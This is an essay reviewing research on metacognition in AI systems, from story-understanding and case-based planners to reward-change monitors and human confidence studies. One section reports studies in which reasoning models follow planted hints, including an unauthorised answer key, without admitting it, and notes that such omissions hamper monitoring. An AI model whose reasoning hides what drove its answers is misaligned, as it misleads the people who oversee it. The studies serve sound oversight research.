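*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) gives the most detailed working example, the story-understanding program Meta-AQUA. The program reads simple computer-generated stories about a household whose lodger, Elvis, smokes marijuana. A police officer with a dog sometimes visits. The program tries to explain any event that is odd or interesting. It starts with general facts about dogs and some cases of gun smuggling, but no knowledge of police dogs.

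In one story, a police dog barks at a vase. Meta-AQUA defines barking as something dogs do only to animate things, so it treats the event as an anomaly. It retrieves from memory the explanation that dogs bark when something threatens them, and guesses that the vase threatened the dog. Lacking more information, it sets the question aside. Later, the officer takes marijuana from the vase and arrests Elvis, and the program reads that the dog barked because it detected the drug. Its guess was wrong, so it stops reading and starts to diagnose the error in its reasoning.

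By this point the program has a trace of its reasoning. For each part of its work, such as generating or verifying an explanation, the trace records the situation, the goal, the chosen strategy and the result. It also records the reasons for each decision, so the program can look up why it proposed the threat explanation.

The next task is blame assignment, or finding what caused the failure. Meta-AQUA has a library of failure patterns, each a small causal graph of one way reasoning goes wrong. The program uses a description of the failure to look up a candidate pattern, matches it to the trace, and checks whether the pattern's conditions hold. If they don't, it tries another. The pattern that fits here describes a learner that meets a new situation, applies a familiar explanation and then finds that a different one was right. The same pattern fits when the program reads a story about a girl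 hitting a ball and assumes she wants to hurt it.

Matching the pattern to the trace reveals three linked faults. The definition of barking was too narrow, the right explanation was missing from memory, and the index for the threat explanation was so general that any barking dog would bring it up.

The pattern also supplies learning goals, which are changes the program should make to its own knowledge. One goal is to reconcile the definition of barking with a dog that barks at a vase. Another is to distinguish the two explanations of barking, which requires generalizing the new one.

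Meta-AQUA then treats learning as a planning problem. It has a toolbox of learning algorithms, and a standard planner orders them by checking what each one needs and what it changes. The resulting plan has four steps:

1. Broaden the concept of barking to include inanimate targets.
2. Generalise the new explanation from this dog and this vase to dogs and containers of contraband.
3. Index the general explanation in memory.
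4. Re-index both explanations together, so that barking at animate things brings up the threat and barking at containers brings up the contraband.

The order matters because the later steps use the definition of barking. If the program indexed the explanations before changing the definition, the indexes would be based on the outdated definition. Order also matters in Cox's example of a lawn mower with a hole in its fuel tank, where the owner should weld the tank before refilling it.

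When a dog in a later story barks at a refrigerator, Meta-AQUA detects no anomaly and predicts contraband before the story mentions any. But in another story the marijuana is under a rug, which is neither animate nor a container, so the program retrieves no explanation. At this point it can't determine whether the explanation is missing from memory or is there but wasn't retrieved. It starts to learn the explanation from scratch, finds a similar one in memory while storing it, merges the two, and indexes the result under hiding places.

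### Symptoms and causes

Cox and Ram separate the symptom of a failure from its cause. They distinguish five symptoms, according to what the program expected and what then happened:

| Symptom | What happened |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | The program expected one outcome and got another. |
| Unexpected success | It expected to fail but succeeded. |
| Impasse | It tried to find an answer and couldn't. |
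| Surprise | It didn't try, and the outcome showed that it should have. |
| False expectation | It expected an event that never came, or tried to solve a problem that has no solution. |

The vase story produced a contradiction and the rug story an impasse. The possible causes are more numerous:

| Where the fault lies | Something was missing | Something was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Novel situation | Incorrect knowledge |
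| Retrieval of knowledge | Missing association | Erroneous association |
| Goals | Missing goal | Poor goal |
| Choice among goals | Forgotten goal | Poor selection |
| Reasoning process | Missing behaviour | Flawed behaviour |
| Choice of reasoning strategy | Missing heuristic | Flawed heuristic |
| Input | Missing input | Noise |
| Attention to input | Missing context | Incorrect context |

A single symptom can have many causes, and several causes can combine, as they did with the vase. Cox and Ram therefore think a system needs to examine its trace before choosing a repair. However, the version of Meta-AQUA they tested could diagnose only the faults in the top two rows. It could find a false belief or a bad index, but not an unsuitable strategy, which is the fault an agent most needs to recognise when deciding whether to retry or switch methods.

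### How well it worked

To test the program, Cox and Ram generated six random sequences of stories, with 166 stories and 4,884 sentences in total. Meta-AQUA read each sequence under three conditions, starting with the same knowledge each time. In the full condition it worked as described above. In the random condition it still diagnosed each failure, but it had no learning goals and no planner. Instead, each fault triggered a particular learning algorithm, and the algorithms ran in random order. In the last condition it didn't learn.

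For every odd or interesting event, the program earned one point for asking a question, another for giving any answer, and a third if the researchers judged the answer correct.

| Run (stories) | Learning goals | Random order | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (34) | 85 | 81 | 50 |
| 2 (30) | 106 | 98 | 43 |
| 3 (28) | 120 | 102 | 60 |
| 4 (24) | 91 | 60 | 46 |
| 5 (22) | 57 | 49 | 27 |
| 6 (28) | 103 | 66 | 54 |
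| Average | 93.7 | 76.0 | 46.7 |

On average, the program scored 103% higher with learning goals than it did without learning, and 66% higher when it learned without them. The version with learning goals scored highest in every run, by 4 to 37 points.

Cox and Ram examine run 4 most closely because the learning algorithms interfered with one another most often there. The program gave 25 correct answers with learning goals, 7 with random ordering and 1 without learning. It learned only 8 times with goals, compared with 26 times with random ordering, so each attempt helped more. On one story, the random version scored 6 points and the version that never learned scored 7. Cox and Ram conclude that badly ordered learning can be worse than none. That is true of single stories, but random ordering still beat no learning over each whole run.

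The results are good evidence that a system with several learning methods should reason about the order in which it uses them, but much weaker evidence that diagnosis helps, because the program diagnosed its failures in both learning conditions. Cox and Ram conclude that introspection is necessary for effective learning, but showing this would require testing a version that learns without diagnosing, which they leave to future research. Removing the learning goals also randomised the order of the repairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the goals from the effect of the order. A fixed rule such as "change concepts first and indexes last" might have achieved much of the gain. The stories also supplied the correct explanations, feedback that an agent working alone often won't get.

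### Checking reasoning against a model of how it should go

A library of failure patterns works only for failures that somebody anticipated. An alternative is to describe how the reasoning should go and treat any departure as a symptom.

Fox's program ROBBIE does this for a case-based planner, which solves a new problem by retrieving an old solution and adapting it. ROBBIE plans walking routes through a simulated town. A separate component contains a model of ideal reasoning, made up of assertions about each stage. One assertion is that the planner retrieved the stored route most similar to the current problem. The component checks these assertions while the planner works. When one fails, it follows causal links to related assertions to look for an earlier error that went unnoticed. For example, it may trace a plan's failure in the street back to a poor retrieval at the start.

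In *Introspective Reasoning in a Case-Based Planner*, the system repairs that kind of error by creating a new index that distinguishes the best stored case from the one it wrongly retrieved. Fox and Leake (1995) explain in *Using Introspective Reasoning to Refine Indexing* that the aim is to have fewer cases to consider and a better chance of adapting the one the system picks.

An expectation can be broken even when the reasoning was sound. If an accident closes a street, a plan may fail although no better reasoning could have predicted the closure. Fox also argues that the model of ideal reasoning must be incomplete, because a system with a perfect and detailed model could use it to solve the original problem and would never fail. So a system can diagnose itself without already knowing the right answer, but it will miss some of its errors.

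ROBBIE generally succeeded more often when it could revise its retrieval as well as store new routes, though the advantage largely disappeared in one anomalous sequence of problems. This is a better test of diagnosis than Meta-AQUA's, because Fox switched the introspective component off altogether for comparison. Still, only the full version could learn new indexes, and a simpler way of learning them might also have helped. ROBBIE could detect and explain many kinds of failure but repair only retrieval.

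In *Evaluating a PSM specification language in Adaptive Design*, Stroulia and Goel use a functional model of the reasoner. Their program, Autognostic, contains a description of another system's tasks, including each task's inputs and outputs and how they should relate. In one simulated test, a robot had to reach a box. One part of its software pushed it towards the box, and another pushed it away from nearby objects. Because the box was itself an object, the two pushes cancelled out when the robot got close, and it oscillated.

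Autognostic detected the failure because the model required each step to produce a clearly non-zero movement. It then traced the flow of information back from the combined movement to the two opposing pushes. The model also included another method for avoiding objects, which reacted only to known obstacles. Autognostic switched to this method, and the robot reached the box. A score for the robot's progress could not have identified which component to replace.

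However, the diagnosis depends on how detailed and complete the model is. Stroulia and Goel found that if a model treats a large, complicated process as one task, Autognostic may not locate the fault precisely enough to suggest a change. If the model leaves out the faulty component, the diagnosis fails.

### What traces and diagnoses cost

Monitoring every step can be very slow. When Autognostic monitored the robot's internal processing, each step took 3.44 seconds on average, compared with 0.08 seconds when it monitored only the robot's progress from outside. In the faster arrangement, Autognostic waited until the robot started repeating itself, then had it perform the task in "slow motion" with full monitoring. A system can therefore avoid much of the time it takes to keep a trace if it can reproduce its failures, or if it can use broken expectations to decide when to look more closely.

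Searching memory also takes a lot of computation. Meta-AQUA recognised that it already had an explanation for the dog and the rug by comparing the new explanation with a list of stored ones, a search that Cox and Ram consider unacceptably demanding. They also accept that diagnosis won't always be worthwhile. When a situation is very complex or information is scarce, the system may be unable to work out the best learning goal and may do better to carry on. They suggest diagnosing only when the available learning methods could interfere with one another. This is fairly close to the position of the decision theorists, who would ask whether a diagnosis could improve a later decision enough to justify the computation.

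The approach also requires human labour, since people wrote Meta-AQUA's failure patterns, ROBBIE's assertions and Autognostic's models by hand. The failure patterns are general, as the stories about the vase and the ball show, so a small library may cover many failures, but the approach still needs one. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes a newer system, MIDCA, whose trace alternates between mental states and mental actions. In the paper's example, a gardening agent sprays invasive plants, kills the native plants next to them and can't explain why. MIDCA treats the missing explanation as a failure of reasoning and diagnoses it by retrieving a pattern from a library, much as Meta-AQUA did.

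All these programs were also easier to trace than neural networks, because their designers knew the reasoning steps and could have the program record each one as it happened. A language model's activations can be stored, but they aren't labelled as beliefs, goals or reasons for a decision. The obvious substitute for such a record is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

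### Can a chain of thought serve as the trace?

A chain of thought takes little storage and is easy to search, and the model can read it back. To support a diagnosis, it must also be faithful, meaning it states the factors that actually determined the answer. A fluent account that leaves out the real cause would lead the system to repair the wrong thing.

Researchers usually test faithfulness with planted hints, as in the study that van Duijn and colleagues recount. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models this way on 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA. Each model answered every question first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint that favoured a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the answer as influenced and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. One kind of hint only reordered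 the options, so there was no hint text to quote. The main analysis therefore covers the other five kinds, with 10,276 influenced answers.

Young used two methods to judge the reasoning. In one, the model Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

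| Source of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
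| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Rates for individual models, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The stricter column is more relevant to diagnosis, because a model may mention the professor and then present its answer as the result of independent reasoning. A search for the word "professor" would count that as an acknowledgement, but such reasoning would mislead a system trying to find out why it chose the answer. By the stricter measure, the reasoning left out the planted cause about three times in ten.

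The exact rates are not very reliable, though. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, while an earlier study reported 39%. Young thinks the more explicit wording of the new hints may partly explain the difference. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed for unrelated reasons. This would matter most for the weaker hints, such as the supposed earlier answer, which changed only 650 answers in nearly 6,000 attempts.

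Traces may also omit helpful influences more often than harmful ones. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A system that relied on such traces would learn more about its failures than about why it succeeded.

Which text the system keeps also matters. In a rougher analysis based on keywords, Young found hints mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) warns that this kind of filtering makes it harder for outsiders to monitor a model. A system that diagnoses itself can mostly avoid the problem by storing its reasoning, not just the explanation it gives the user.

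### Reasoning that had to be written out

Hints are an unfavourable test of the chain of thought because a model can copy an answer from a planted key without writing any working or mentioning the hint. A long calculation is different if the model can't complete it without writing down intermediate results. Young attributes a related point about safety monitoring to Baker and colleagues, who say that a chain of thought can be very informative without reflecting everything that happens inside the model.

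*Reasoning Theater* provides the best evidence for this reply. It stopped DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points in their reasoning and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: probing the activations, forcing the model to answer immediately, and having a second model read the text so far and judge whether the first had settled on an answer. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, well before the second model could tell from the text. On GPQA, which requires more reasoning, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

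The mismatch is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, where 0 means that they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap shrank only partly on the harder questions. The text seems to be a better record when the model needs it to find the answer.

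The same problem can therefore leave an informative trace in one model and an uninformative one in another. On MMLU, the largest DeepSeek model's answer could be decoded almost immediately, while the activations of a version with 1.5 billion parameters contained little information about its answer until the second half of its reasoning. As models improve, they will probably solve more problems without needing to write out the steps, and their traces for those problems may become less informative.

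The text is also better at showing that the model's confidence shifted than at showing where. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes detected large shifts in the model's internal confidence. But the researchers got inconsistent results when they checked whether the written change of mind and the internal shift occurred at the same point. Blame assignment needs that location because its purpose is to find the faulty step.

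One way to test whether a reasoning step affected the answer is to change the step and see whether the answer changes. Young describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut a model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks. A system could use the same method on itself by correcting a suspect step and continuing from there. If the answer changes, the step probably mattered. This takes extra runs, but it doesn't rely on the model's own account of why it gave its answer.

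For the agent with thirty problems, a chain of thought should be most useful for finding a mistake in a long derivation, since the later lines build on it. It may be much less useful for explaining why the agent chose its method, because the model could have made that choice before writing anything.

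## The anomaly view: compare results with expectations

An agent with no reliable record of its reasoning can still notice that its work isn't going as it should. If it normally solves a kind of problem in two minutes and has already spent ten, it has reason to stop and reconsider, whatever the cause. Defenders of the anomaly view think this is most of what a system needs. They would give the system explicit expectations about its own performance, an alarm for when results differ from those expectations, and a few responses that help with many kinds of trouble.

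Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), describe two machines that lacked such expectations. One was a robot vehicle in the Grand Challenge, a driverless race run by the American defence research agency DARPA. It drove into a fence it couldn't see and kept trying to go forward. The other was a satellite that was instructed to turn towards an object away from Earth, but not to turn back. Its antenna then pointed the wrong way to receive further commands. The vehicle could have recovered without knowing anything about fences. If it had expected to move forward, it could have detected that something was wrong, and so could the satellite if it had expected to hear from Earth regularly. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, in *The Metacognitive Loop*, add that even small random movements would have been better than staying stuck.

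*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) argues that a system should monitor its own performance rather than the world, because the world is too large and changeable to model in full and nobody can say in advance which parts will matter. The system is small by comparison, and its designers know how to measure its success. Any change in the world that harms performance will show up in those measures, and the system can usually ignore other changes.

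In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, Schmill, Oates and colleagues acknowledge evidence that thinking about one's own thinking can make decisions worse, but suggest that this may happen only when the original thinking was working well enough. A broken expectation is evidence that it wasn't, so it is a sensible trigger for closer monitoring. Autognostic used much the same trigger for its "slow motion" replay of a robot's failure.

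### Note, assess, guide

Anderson and Perlis call their procedure the metacognitive loop. The system first notes an anomaly, which is any departure from what it expected. It then assesses how serious the anomaly is, what probably caused it and what responses are possible. It carries out one response and checks whether it works. If it doesn't, the system tries another.

The loop grew out of active logic, a formal system for reasoning that Perlis and others had been developing since the late 1980s. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, and no general procedure can check whether a rich set of beliefs contains one. Active logic gets around this by treating inference as a process that takes time, so only conclusions the system has already drawn can affect what it does next. If its beliefs at step i include both P and not-P, a rule records the conflict at step i + 1. The system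 can then stop using both beliefs until it has worked out which is wrong. It can't detect contradictions it hasn't yet derived, but Anderson and Perlis accept this because no reasoner could find them all.

One early application was a program that moved trains on request. A user would ask for the Boston train to go to New York, see the wrong train leave, say no, and repeat the request word for word. The original program sent the same train again. The version with the loop detected the contradiction, inferred that it might have misunderstood "the Boston train", and chose a different one. If there was no other train in Boston, it asked the user for the train's name. A later version also expected users to answer its questions within a time limit. If a user stayed silent, it repeated the question, then asked whether everything was all right, and eventually stopped expecting an answer.

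Haidarian and colleagues think a short list of responses covers almost any anomaly. Their list includes trying again, asking for help, checking the equipment and giving up. A system can do any of these without knowing what went wrong, but it still has to decide which to try first.

### From symptom to response

The first versions of the loop each worked with only one application. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues (2007), in *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, set out what a general-purpose monitor would need. It must have enough information about the host system's sensors, actions and results to detect broken expectations, and it must recommend specific changes and check whether they helped, all in real time. They assume that systems fail in only a few general ways, even though the particular mishaps are endless.

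Their monitor has three layers. The first contains kinds of symptom, such as an expected reward that didn't arrive. The second contains kinds of failure, such as a broken sensor or an outdated model of the world, and the third contains kinds of response. The designer connects the host's own expectations to the first layer and its available actions to the third. In Schmill and colleagues' version, the layers form a Bayesian network, a set of statements linked by probabilities so that evidence for one changes the probability of the others. Earlier versions went straight from symptom to response. The middle layer is there because a symptom can have several causes, as in Meta-AQUA, and some failures can be recognized only from several symptoms together.

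Suppose a robot has to drive to a certain spot. Cox, Oates and Perlis (2011), in *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture*, give the expectation "be at location X within ten seconds" as an example. If the wheels turn but the position reading hasn't changed after ten seconds, the monitor detects that an expected change didn't happen. The cause could be a hidden obstacle or a faulty position sensor.

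Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot meets a hidden obstacle on 2% of drives, and that an obstacle leaves the reading unchanged 90% of the time. Suppose also that the sensor develops a fault on 1% of drives, and that 60% of faults freeze the reading. The weights are then 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for an obstacle and 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 for a fault, so an obstacle is three times as likely as a fault (75% to 25%).

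Next the monitor ranks the responses. Schmill and colleagues multiply each response's cost by its probability of failure, and a lower result is better. Suppose taking another route works 80% of the time if there is an obstacle, restarting the sensor works 80% of the time if the sensor is faulty, and neither helps with the other problem.

| Response | Time | Chance of working | Time × chance of failing |
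|---|---|---|---|
| Back up and take another route | 20 s | 60% | 8 |
| Restart the position sensor | 15 s | 20% | 12 |
| Call a person | 300 s | 95% | 15 |

The robot backs up and tries another route. If the reading still doesn't change, an obstacle becomes less likely, and the probability of a sensor fault rises from 25% to 62.5%. Restarting the sensor now has a 50% chance of working and a score of 7.5, so the robot does that next. If that fails too, it calls a person.

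The ranking rule is flawed because it counts the time and other resources a response uses only when the response fails. A call for help that was certain to work would score zero and come first, even if it took an hour. Cox, Oates and Perlis describe a version that picks the response with the highest expected utility, which can avoid this problem.

Unlike the decision theorists' table, the network contains information about causes and remedies, and it works without a trace of the robot's reasoning. But someone has to supply the probabilities, or the system has to learn them. Schmill and colleagues also had not settled how a monitor should decide that a response has failed, which is hard to judge because some repairs take time to work.

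A pilot study with the tank game Bolo shows how general responses can lead to a specific solution. The program had a plan for capturing gun posts by driving over them, which worked until an armoured post destroyed its tank. The monitor compared this post with those it had captured and identified the armour as the difference. It had no record of an action that would reduce armour, so it ranked its actions by their estimated chance of helping and tried them until it found that shooting worked. This way of learning is impractical for most real robots because, unlike tanks in the game, they are not replaced when destroyed.

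### The changed-reward experiment

The best quantitative evidence comes from Anderson and colleagues, who tested a simpler monitor made for one task. They put a learner in an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how valuable each move is from each square and updates it after every move. It chose the move with the highest value in the table 95% of the time and a random move otherwise. After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards, and the learner made another 10,000 moves. They tested 22 different changes, with 20 runs of each.

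The plain learner adapts eventually, because it never stops updating its table. To find out how much the size of a change matters, the researchers estimated it as follows:

size = (squares where the best direction changes) / 16 + 3 if a penalty becomes a reward + 1 if a reward becomes a penalty

Swapping rewards of 19 and 21 is a change of size 0, while swapping rewards of 10 and −10 is a change of size 64/16 + 3 + 1 = 8. The plain learner did worse after larger changes, with a correlation of −0.85 between the size of the change and later performance.

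The other learners had monitors. The simple monitor discarded everything the learner had learned and started over after three unexpected rewards in a row. The sensitive monitor also counted a reward as a surprise if it took three times as long to reach as expected, and counted a fall in average reward to 85% of the expected level as a surprise too. Two variants detected surprises the same way but responded with more exploration, raising the share of random moves to 80%. One held it there for 2,000 moves, and the other reduced it gradually over the same period. A graded monitor scored the seriousness of each surprise. It started over only if the scores of three surprises added up to more than 7, and otherwise explored more for a while.

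The scores are the average reward per move after the change, as a share of what a perfect policy would earn:

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.530 |
| Simple monitor, starts over | 0.545 |
| Sensitive monitor, starts over | 0.546 |
| Sensitive monitor, steady exploration | 0.510 |
| Sensitive monitor, declining exploration | 0.526 |
| Graded monitor | 0.567 |

On average, the graded monitor beat the plain learner by about 7%, and the simple monitor beat it by about 3%. These gains are small, but the simple monitor's advantage grew with the size of the change (a correlation of 0.79). After the smallest changes, the simple monitor did worse than the plain learner because it discarded a policy that was still good.

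The two exploring learners had the lowest averages but did best over the last 2,000 moves. In that period, steady exploration scored 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the plain learner and 0.64 for the sensitive monitor that started over. The best response therefore depends on how long the new conditions will last, which an alarm does not indicate.

The graded monitor's lead may be slightly overstated, since the researchers designed its rules after seeing how the simpler monitors did on the same test. But the baseline was also strong, because it never stopped learning. Many systems have a fixed policy once they are in use, often because random exploration would be dangerous. Anderson and colleagues expect monitoring to matter more for these systems, because they won't recover by themselves, but the experiment didn't include one.

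A system shouldn't always learn more after a surprise. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) proposes a learner that monitors the stability of its own learning, restricts learning when it becomes unstable, and gradually restores it as stability returns. If the rewards have really changed, the learner should revise its policy quickly, but if the feedback has become unreliable, quick revision would ruin a good policy. The alarm can look the same in both cases, so there is good reason to assess its cause before responding.

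### Predicting a failure before it happens

All these alarms go off after something has gone wrong, which is too late to stop a drone from hitting a tree. Roboticists have therefore developed introspective perception, in which a second model learns to predict when a robot's vision system will fail. Broken expectations can supply the training data. If the vision system reports a clear path and a depth sensor then detects an obstacle, the image becomes an example of failure, while images that led to correct reports become examples of success. Once trained, the second model estimates how likely the vision system is to misread each new image, so the robot can slow down or switch to another sensor before it acts.

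If an unnecessary stop loses 2 points and a crash loses 100, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a crash exceeds about 2%. The second model therefore has to be well calibrated at low probabilities, which requires many examples of rare failures. A model that has learned to predict failures from glare may not predict those caused by fog. A predictor whose only input is the image also isn't introspective in a strong sense, because an outside observer with the same images and record of failures could make the same predictions.

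### What the alarms miss

Comparing results with expectations misses errors that produce normal-looking results. If the agent with thirty problems makes an algebra mistake but gets a plausible answer in the usual time, the result meets all its expectations about time and form. The best remedy is to choose expectations that wrong answers are likely to violate. For example, substituting a solution back into the original equation is a far better check than asking whether the number looks reasonable. But many tasks, such as judging a historical argument, have no check of this kind.

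A system may also miss an improvement. In the grid, a learner that had found a penalty in one corner avoided it, and so rarely discovered that the penalty had become a reward. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an alarm could trigger a deliberate search of neglected squares. That would help only when something else sets off the alarm, because the system can't detect a reward it never encounters.

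False alarms are the opposite problem. In some runs the sensitive monitor went through three or four policies, although the rewards changed only once and had no random variation. Anderson and colleagues say that monitoring improves performance when D × V > F × I, where D is the number of true alarms, V the average gain from responding to one, F the number of false alarms and I the average loss from each. If responding to a real change gains 300 points and an unnecessary restart loses 50, monitoring improves performance as long as there are fewer than six false alarms for each true one.

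Waiting for several surprises in a row reduces false alarms. Suppose one reward in ten looks wrong by chance. An alarm that responds to every surprise will go off about once every 10 rewards, while one that waits for three in a row will go off about once every 1,100. After a real change, the slower alarm responds in three rewards if every reward looks wrong, but takes 14 on average if only half do.

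According to Haidarian and colleagues, the designer supplies the initial expectations, and the system then adjusts them or learns new ones. This is easy in the grid, where the learner can expect the rewards it received before, but much harder for an agent whose problems are all different. The system may also never detect a slow decline in performance if it keeps updating its expectations to match, so at least some expectations should stay fixed.

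More basically, this may not count as monitoring one's reasoning. Cox, Oates and Perlis concede that the grid-world version wasn't strictly metacognitive, because it monitored behaviour and not beliefs. A system can detect an anomaly without insight into what produced it, and the same may be true of a language model that reports something odd about its own state. In the gardening system MIDCA, Cox and colleagues apply expectations to the reasoning itself. For example, there should be a plan in memory after planning, and if there isn't, the planning has gone wrong. This check detects when the planner returns no plan, but not when it returns a bad one.

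Until a result first violates an expectation, the loop has little information about how well the task is going. Cox, Oates and Perlis point out that neither the loop nor Meta-AQUA has any feeling of confidence while it works, so neither can judge whether it is getting close to an answer.

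## The confidence view: rely on the system's own sense of how it is doing

People have the feeling of confidence that Meta-AQUA and the metacognitive loop lacked, and they use it all the time. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, compare this feeling to a thermostat, which tracks the temperature in the background and turns the furnace on or off. People act on an answer when they feel sure of it. When they feel unsure, they hesitate, look for more information or try another approach, and when the task seems beyond them, they ask for help or give up.

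Ackerman and Thompson give the example of an engineer designing a bridge. She takes the job because similar ones have gone well. Her first design feels only fairly good, so she works on a second. That one still bothers her, and after more thought she realises it will exceed the budget. She calls a colleague to ask about other materials, finds a combination that works, and stops once she is confident in it.

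The engineer did all this without a performance profile for bridge design, a library of failure patterns or a list of explicit expectations, all of which somebody would have had to build. That is the best argument for relying on confidence. A rough feeling takes almost no effort, comes with the answer, and applies to bridges as well as anagrams. It led the engineer to examine her design, though it didn't tell her what was wrong with it.

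### What each feeling is for

**Feeling of knowing.** The sense of knowing a fact that one can't recall helps determine how long one searches for it. Ackerman and Thompson describe a similar early impression for problems that need reasoning, the judgment of solvability. They think it determines whether a person tries the problem. People can sometimes tell very quickly whether a problem has a solution, but they often fail to spot unsolvable ones and waste time on them.

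**Feeling of rightness.** A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. In experiments on such first answers, people respond quickly, often against a deadline, rate how right their answer feels, and then get a chance to reconsider it. They seldom change an answer that feels right, and the weaker the feeling, the longer they rethink the answer and the more often they change it. The feeling therefore seems to control whether a person thinks again, so a strong feeling that "10 cents" is right prevents the correction.

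When people rate their confidence every few seconds while working on a problem, it tends to rise, but the level they require before answering falls. Someone might insist on 90% in the first ten seconds and settle for 50% after a minute. This is a crude stopping rule that requires only the elapsed time and a feeling of confidence. People sometimes give answers they are only 20% sure of, even when they could say "I don't know", which is a bad strategy in an exam that deducts points for errors.

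A student uses a **judgment of learning**, a forecast of later recall, to decide what to keep studying. The forecast concerns a future test, so confidence in today's answer is a poor substitute for it, as Nelson and Narens's overconfident students found.

None of these feelings measures the value of computation. People often keep collecting information after it has stopped being useful, even when they have to pay for it. Ackerman and Thompson suggest that people are trying to reach a target level of confidence, and that more information raises confidence whether or not it improves the decision.

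### Where the feelings come from

Psychologists mostly think that people infer how confident to feel from cues, such as how quickly an answer came to mind or how familiar the material is, rather than directly sensing how sound their reasoning was. People usually don't know they are doing this. Their confidence is based on the cues, so it is only as accurate as the cues are.

The main evidence is that changing a cue can change the feeling without changing the quality of the answer. Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment by Topolinski and Reber (2010), who showed people a problem, such as an anagram or an equation, followed by a proposed solution. People accepted both right and wrong solutions more often when they appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300. The delay was unrelated to whether a solution was correct, so the speed itself must have made the solution seem true.

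Other cues are misleading. People judge the anagram HIWEN to be easier than HNWEI because they can pronounce it, but pronounceable anagrams are harder to solve. Familiar subject matter makes people more confident in their logical reasoning but sometimes makes it worse.

Cues are often right, though. Problems that suggest two conflicting answers really are harder, and people feel less sure of their answers to them. Ball and Richardson (2025), in an editorial on recent metareasoning research, describe studies by Mata in which people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, both on general-knowledge questions and on trick problems like the bat and ball. But they were about as confident in wrong answers to the trick problems as in right answers to the knowledge questions. Someone who used confidence to choose which answers to recheck would do fairly well within either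 set, but in a mixed exam would recheck too many of the knowledge questions and miss many of the trick problems.

Practice doesn't necessarily fix this. In one study that Ackerman and Thompson cite, training students to solve hard logic problems reduced their overconfidence but left them no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

Servajean and Servajean's preferred measure, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, is meant to show how good someone is at judging their own answers, whatever their skill at the task. The calculation starts with skill:

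d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Suppose the task is to label sentences as positive or negative. The hit rate is the share of positive sentences labelled positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences labelled positive. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

Say Anna and Ben each label 1,000 sentences, half of them positive, and each gets 420 right in both halves. Their hit rate is 84% and their false-alarm rate is 16%, so d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2 for both. They also mark each answer "sure" or "unsure":

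| | Sure, among 840 right answers | Sure, among 160 wrong answers | d′ | meta-d′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 500 | 23 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 500 | 57 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who was sure of 500 right answers would also be sure of about 23 wrong ones, so Anna is using all the evidence she has. Ben is as skilled as Anna at the task, but his ratings are only as good as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, so he is much worse at knowing when he has failed.

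Servajean and Servajean found that GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 when it judged the sentiment of sentences to 0.73 when it judged whether they came from speech or writing. Its ratio was nearly the same on both tasks, 0.86 and 0.87, so the AUROC fell because the second task was harder, not because GPT-5's self-monitoring was worse.

The ratio has flaws, but *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared it with many alternatives and found none that clearly outperformed it. A bigger limitation for language models is that the ratio requires a choice between two options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that an open question has no such choice. If researchers treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options anyway, they calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of results, and the ratio comes out near 1 whatever the model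 does.

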